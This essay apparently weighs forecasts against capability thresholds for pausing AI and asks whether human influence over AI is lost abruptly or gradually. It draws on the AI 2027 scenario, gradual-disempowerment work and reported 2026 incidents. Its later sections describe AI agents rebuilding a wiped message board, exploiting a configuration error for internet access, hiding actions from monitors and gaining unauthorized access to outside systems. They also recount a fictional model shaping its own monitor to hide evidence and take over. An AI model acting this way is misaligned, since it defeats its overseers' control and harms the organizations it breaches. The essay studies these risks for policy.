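But agreeing on a pause doesn't settle how to get one. Suppose a campaign can work for a national law that would take two years and raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points, or for a treaty that would take four years and raise it by 5. If influence has an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and a 50 percent chance of lasting four, the expected gain is 1.6 points from the law and 2.5 from the treaty. If the chance of lasting four years is only 30 percent, the treaty's expected gain falls to 1.5 points, slightly less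 than the law's. The campaigners want a pause in both cases, but they need a forecast to choose between the law and the treaty. The post acknowledges that a good estimate can be worth making, both to guide one's own work and to persuade others.

### Acting at a threshold

A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated action once a stated capability or danger sign appears, whatever the date. For example, a company might promise to stop training a model if the model can copy itself to outside computers without help, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040.

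People who disagree about timelines can therefore accept the same commitment without persuading each other. Someone who expects the ability in 2040 will think the commitment imposes almost no burden for years, while someone who expects it in 2027 will think the commitment is urgent. Thresholds also avoid much of the trouble with a date that nobody can recognize, because a test can show whether a model copies itself, whereas nothing can show how much influence a group has left. And the commitment still holds if a forecast year passes without the ability appearing.

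*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, applies a similar idea to whole countries. In a podcast summary of the proposal, Rodriguez and Cox describe a slowdown followed by a pause when AI surpasses top human experts, which the plan projects for the mid-2030s. Each country would regulate its own companies, and countries would check one another's compliance without a single global regulator. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and the proposal estimates that monitoring hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

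Kokotajlo and his co-authors think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt this plan or something like it. Even if they do, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The pause in Plan A starts when AI reaches a certain level of capability, not on a set date, but governments still face a deadline because they have to reach an agreement before then. Kokotajlo's own forecast gives a 28 percent chance that AI at about that level will arrive before January 2029, but a treaty that takes four years would not come into force until late 2030. The plan therefore has to slow AI down well before the pause.

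Even a threshold set by a single company must leave enough time to respond. Suppose the danger depends on the length of the tasks AI can complete, and that length doubles at a steady rate. The table gives the highest threshold that still leaves enough time, as a fraction of the dangerous level.

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
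| 12 months | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 24 months | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/256 |

If AI becomes dangerous when it can complete 1,000-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months, a company that needs a year to respond must start when AI can complete 125-hour tasks. A government that needs two years must start at about 16 hours. If the doubling time then falls to three months, AI will reach the dangerous level 18 months after the government starts, six months before the government is ready.

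A threshold replaces a forecast of when AI will become dangerous with a forecast of how quickly it will become dangerous after crossing the threshold. This forecast is usually easier to use. If progress stalls for five years before AI reaches the threshold, a government that relies on the threshold loses nothing, while one that planned to act in a particular year might act five years too soon. The threshold still fails if progress suddenly accelerates after AI crosses it, which is most likely if AI is by then improving itself.

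If the response is slow, people also have to start it while the systems still look harmless. Companies will object that AI capable of 16-hour tasks is nowhere near dangerous, and under the assumptions above they will be right. Raising the threshold to 250 hours would make it easier to defend but leave only eight months to respond.

People can also be slow to notice that AI has crossed a threshold, just as OpenAI took two months to understand its agents' unauthorized traffic. With a doubling time of four months, a threshold of 125 hours has to be lowered to about 88 hours to allow for a two-month delay.

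The rule for uncertain cases matters as much as the threshold. A critic complained in an online discussion that AI companies want to wait until tests show a system is dangerous, when most other industries have to show that a product is safe. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in 70 percent of the models that have it. If a company stops only when the test is positive, it will continue with 30 percent of the dangerous models. If it continues only when it has good evidence of safety, it will let fewer dangerous models through but also stop some harmless ones.

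A company that promises to stop at a threshold can also break that promise. It has little to lose by stopping while the threshold is far away and the most to lose when the threshold is close, because by then its model is valuable and its rivals may be about to overtake it. Fearon's rising power likewise could not bind itself to a generous deal it would later regret. A date set in advance would be no more binding. Outside inspection, as in Plan A, or a law with penalties gives rivals more reason to trust the promise, but either takes longer to arrange than a company's announcement and has to be in place before AI reaches the threshold.

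Anyone who sets a threshold also has to say what it must come before, which leads back to something like the point of no return (PONR). A November 2025 research agenda on AI "red lines", or limits that AI must not cross, links to Kokotajlo's original post. Kokotajlo had already published a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* in September 2022, less than two years after the original.

### What a campaign could announce

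A movement may still want one year because it is easy to remember. A commenter on Ord's essay suggested giving three numbers: the median, and the dates by which the chance reaches 25 and 75 percent. American universities report the test scores of admitted students in much the same way, and parents and high school students seem to understand them. The person who had asked for something simpler replied that three numbers would only add confusion for more than 90 percent of people, though neither of them had tested this.

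A threshold may be easier to explain. People can understand the demand "No company should train AI that can copy itself and escape" without any probabilities, and they could later check whether it was met. Campaigners would still need a range of dates for their budget and hiring, because a threshold doesn't show how quickly they have to win.

Planners could also set a date for reviewing their own strategy instead of predicting a point of no return. A campaign might announce that it will work for a national law until October 2027, then compare its progress with the latest forecasts and decide whether to continue. Its supporters would have a common date to work toward, without anyone having to claim that it will be too late to act after that.

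## Whether influence over AI is lost at once and for good

A single date describes the loss of influence over AI fairly well if people lose it abruptly and never regain it. In that case, a campaign that reviews its plans once a year is taking a risk, because its influence can vanish between reviews. A date is misleading if influence declines over decades, or if people can win it back after an accident or an election. Writers on AI risk have described all of these possibilities, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence about them.

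### One vote in October 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes an abrupt loss of influence over AI. After a leak, a committee of executives and government officials decides whether to race on or slow down. In one ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model, Agent-4, which leads to an AI takeover. Two members switching sides would be enough to produce the other ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and humans stay in control.

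In AI 2027, after the oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The committee could still change its mind in November, but by then Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it and makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would persuade its members to stop. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

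The loss takes only two months because research has become so fast, while the committee can't deliberate any faster than before. By September the company is making a year's worth of progress in algorithms, at the old pace, every week, which adds up to almost nine years' worth in two months.

Even in this story, people lose their influence at different times. Rival American companies ask for regulation in July, but the leading company already has the president's support. The worried researchers lose the argument in October. In November China's leader offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president turns him down. The better ending also leaves most people with little say. Rodriguez and Cox call it an "irreversible concentration of power".

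A story can show how one decision might settle everything, but not how likely that is. The committee's vote is so decisive partly because the AI Futures Project wanted to write a more hopeful ending that began from the same situation, and needed a point where the two endings could split. The plot also requires the model to be weak enough in October for the committee to shut it down, but strong enough a few months later that nobody can.

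*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario with three closely matched companies, questions whether anyone could simply shut Agent-4 down. If nobody could, the committee had lost its influence before it voted. One of the original scenario's writers has responded to such doubts by suggesting that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at corporate politics, and that the committee could act before Agent-4 learned of its decision.

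### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a decisive vote or a plot by an AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Consumers and voters have some direct influence, but governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law, and companies need workers and customers.

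In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers' pay has made up around 60 percent for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on taxing their citizens, and have less need to listen to them.

Life might even improve at first. Crime could fall, public services could get better, and people could live comfortably on government payments. They could still vote, but politicians would rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws that voters could no longer understand.

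Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and shares the money among its citizens, people keep their incomes but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible". In the past even a totalitarian ruler needed human police, who could refuse orders, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A ruler with AI police and AI workers might have neither problem. This is a strong argument that people could not regain influence at the end of the process, but it applies only once AI can replace nearly everyone a government relies on. Until then people can strike, refuse orders or vote for someone else, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene.

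Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI isn't enough to make the loss of influence permanent. People may keep the right to overrule a system, the means to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when none of these offers a realistic way to reverse it. For example, a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients can return to human doctors while it still employs some. If every hospital has dismissed its doctors and the medical schools have closed, returning could take decades.

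Forecasters can still predict a gradual loss of influence, though less exactly. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 80 percent of that chance between 2030 and 2040. A slow decline could also end abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that small harms accumulate until a single event causes an irreversible collapse.

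*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anyone who can interrupt that progress may also be able to halt the decline.

### Concern that comes and goes

When a reader told Alfour that political will fluctuates, he answered that institutions could become too captive for it to return. Both could be right about different periods. Political will might rise and fall for years while officials, companies and voters can still act independently, then stop mattering once they can't. If so, the disagreement is about how long they will still be able to act independently.

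In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Guest (2023) describes how influence might grow during that period. A risk awareness moment is a time after which a particular audience is worried enough about extreme risks from AI for extreme measures to become possible, though not inevitable. The audience depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be worried, while a national law would need people in government, and perhaps the public, to be worried too.

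Such a moment may never come, for instance if AI improves too quickly for the public to change its mind. It may also come very late. Guest expects that a serious accident or visibly powerful AI could cause one, but by then AI might be close to being able to cause an existential catastrophe. A group's influence could therefore be greatest shortly before it ends, so campaigners who see concern rising can't assume they have plenty of time.

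Even governments convinced that AI is dangerous might be unable to act quickly, might think its benefits are worth the danger, or might not trust one another to keep an agreement.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no "fire alarm" for AI. He meant that there would never be a time before the end when everyone knew they could say that AGI was imminent, and act on it, without looking foolish. The part about speaking looks doubtful after 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies called for slower progress. But it is harder to dismiss his doubt about acting, because agreeing to stop is much harder than talking openly about a danger.

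*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives another reason for doubt. People now disagree so much about what is true and whom to trust that a warning which might once have united a country can be "reframed, dismissed, or drowned in noise". Political will would then not return, even though no AI had captured any institution.

### Companies that could stop themselves

A 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues helps explain what the year's events show about influence over AI by distinguishing technical control from institutional control. Technical control means being able to monitor, restrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A company with a working off switch has technical control, but if no outsider can order the company to use it, outsiders have no institutional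 control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone. People can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one, so a company that fails to contain an agent may still be able to end the whole project.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this description. That summer, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using without permission, and the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

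During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI had lost some control over individual agents, but its leaders still controlled training, which they paused and later resumed.

OpenAI was able to pause, but that doesn't show that anyone else could have made it do so. The company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. A pilot review earlier in the year gave METR and Redwood Research information about OpenAI's internal systems but no authority over the company. They found several weaknesses in those systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected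 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

After OpenAI disclosed its problems, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic partly recovered control by learning what its models had done, but it learned too late to prevent the incidents.

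Company leaders also became more willing to discuss the danger. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. After Amodei called for slower progress, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

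This comes close to a risk awareness moment among the heads of the leading companies. It also illustrates Guest's warning that awareness isn't enough, because each company can slow only its own work.

Financial commitments may be making it harder for AI companies to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting for years. An executive bound by such agreements can still order a pause, but a long one would be far more expensive than it would have been a few years ago. A count of pauses would miss this kind of gradual loss of influence.

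### Governments that held back

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a move toward lighter regulation. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to ensure the companies fix any problems.

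Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. An auditor could report that a model was dangerous, but the accord gives auditors no power to halt the model's training.

The American government has kept its legal power over AI companies and mostly chosen not to use it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation in favor of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Vance had read *AI 2027*, so knowing about the danger evidently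 doesn't guarantee support for regulation. This was a defeat for people campaigning for a binding law, but a later government or Congress could reverse it.

Some officials have since moved toward more oversight instead. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials in October, and that it soon adopted its charter. The group is considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several of the companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives. Such testimony would give outsiders more control than the accord does, though over information rather than training.

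The task force has also met with the signatory companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. These are small gains for outsiders, and the White House could still abandon them.

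Concern in Congress has grown too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* blames weak enforcement of good safety practices on how few policymakers believe there is a problem. The post counts 39 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. It claims the number doubles about every five and a half months, but if the handful was five, growth to 39 over that period would mean doubling about every 14 months, so the faster rate could describe only a recent stretch.

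The 39 members are still only about 7 percent of Congress. But 18 are Republicans and 21 are Democrats, which so far counts against Kokotajlo's fear that the subject would become hopelessly partisan.

European legislators have postponed some of the AI Act's duties, which delays their use of influence over AI but doesn't end that influence. The delay could still do harm if AI becomes harder to regulate in the meantime.

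Together these events are evidence against the claim that everyone's influence has already run out. Concern has grown, at least among company leaders and some legislators, which fits the view that political will can return. But the events don't rule out an abrupt loss of influence. *AI 2027* also describes a public scandal, angry legislators and a new oversight body in the last months before humans lose control, so a world heading for that outcome could look much like 2026.

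### Telling the models apart

Some future observations would be more informative.

| Observation | What it would favor | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company lets its best model design both the next model and the system that monitors it | An abrupt end | People could soon lose the information they need to change course |
| Pay for work falls steadily as a share of the economy, and voters have less effect on policy | A slow decline | Governments need people less |
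| A government that had refused to regulate AI passes a binding law after an accident | Influence that returns | Political will came back and had an effect |
| Voters elect a government that promises to restrict AI, and it finds that it can't | A permanent loss, as Alfour describes | Political will came back, but institutions could no longer act on it |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measurements that would reveal a slow decline in human influence. Researchers could track AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. They could also track how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Because labor's share of the American economy has been stable, a long fall would stand out, though a drop of a point or two could be ordinary variation.

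An abrupt loss of influence is harder to detect, because a lack of warnings could mean either that AI is safe or that it is hiding the evidence. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, people make fun of AI safety researchers in 2028 because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Getting earlier evidence requires watching what companies delegate to AI, and an outside auditor with enough access could check what the first row of the table describes.

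How abruptly people would lose their influence also depends on how fast companies develop AI. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). If it took that long, a committee that voted the wrong way might have years to discover its mistake.

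Some evidence about American political will should arrive soon. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of Trump's announcement, around the start of February 2027. If the government then gives auditors the power to stop a training run, outsiders will have gained institutional control they lacked throughout 2026. If the companies miss the deadline for an external auditor and the government does nothing, that will suggest September's concern had little lasting effect on the people with the power to regulate.
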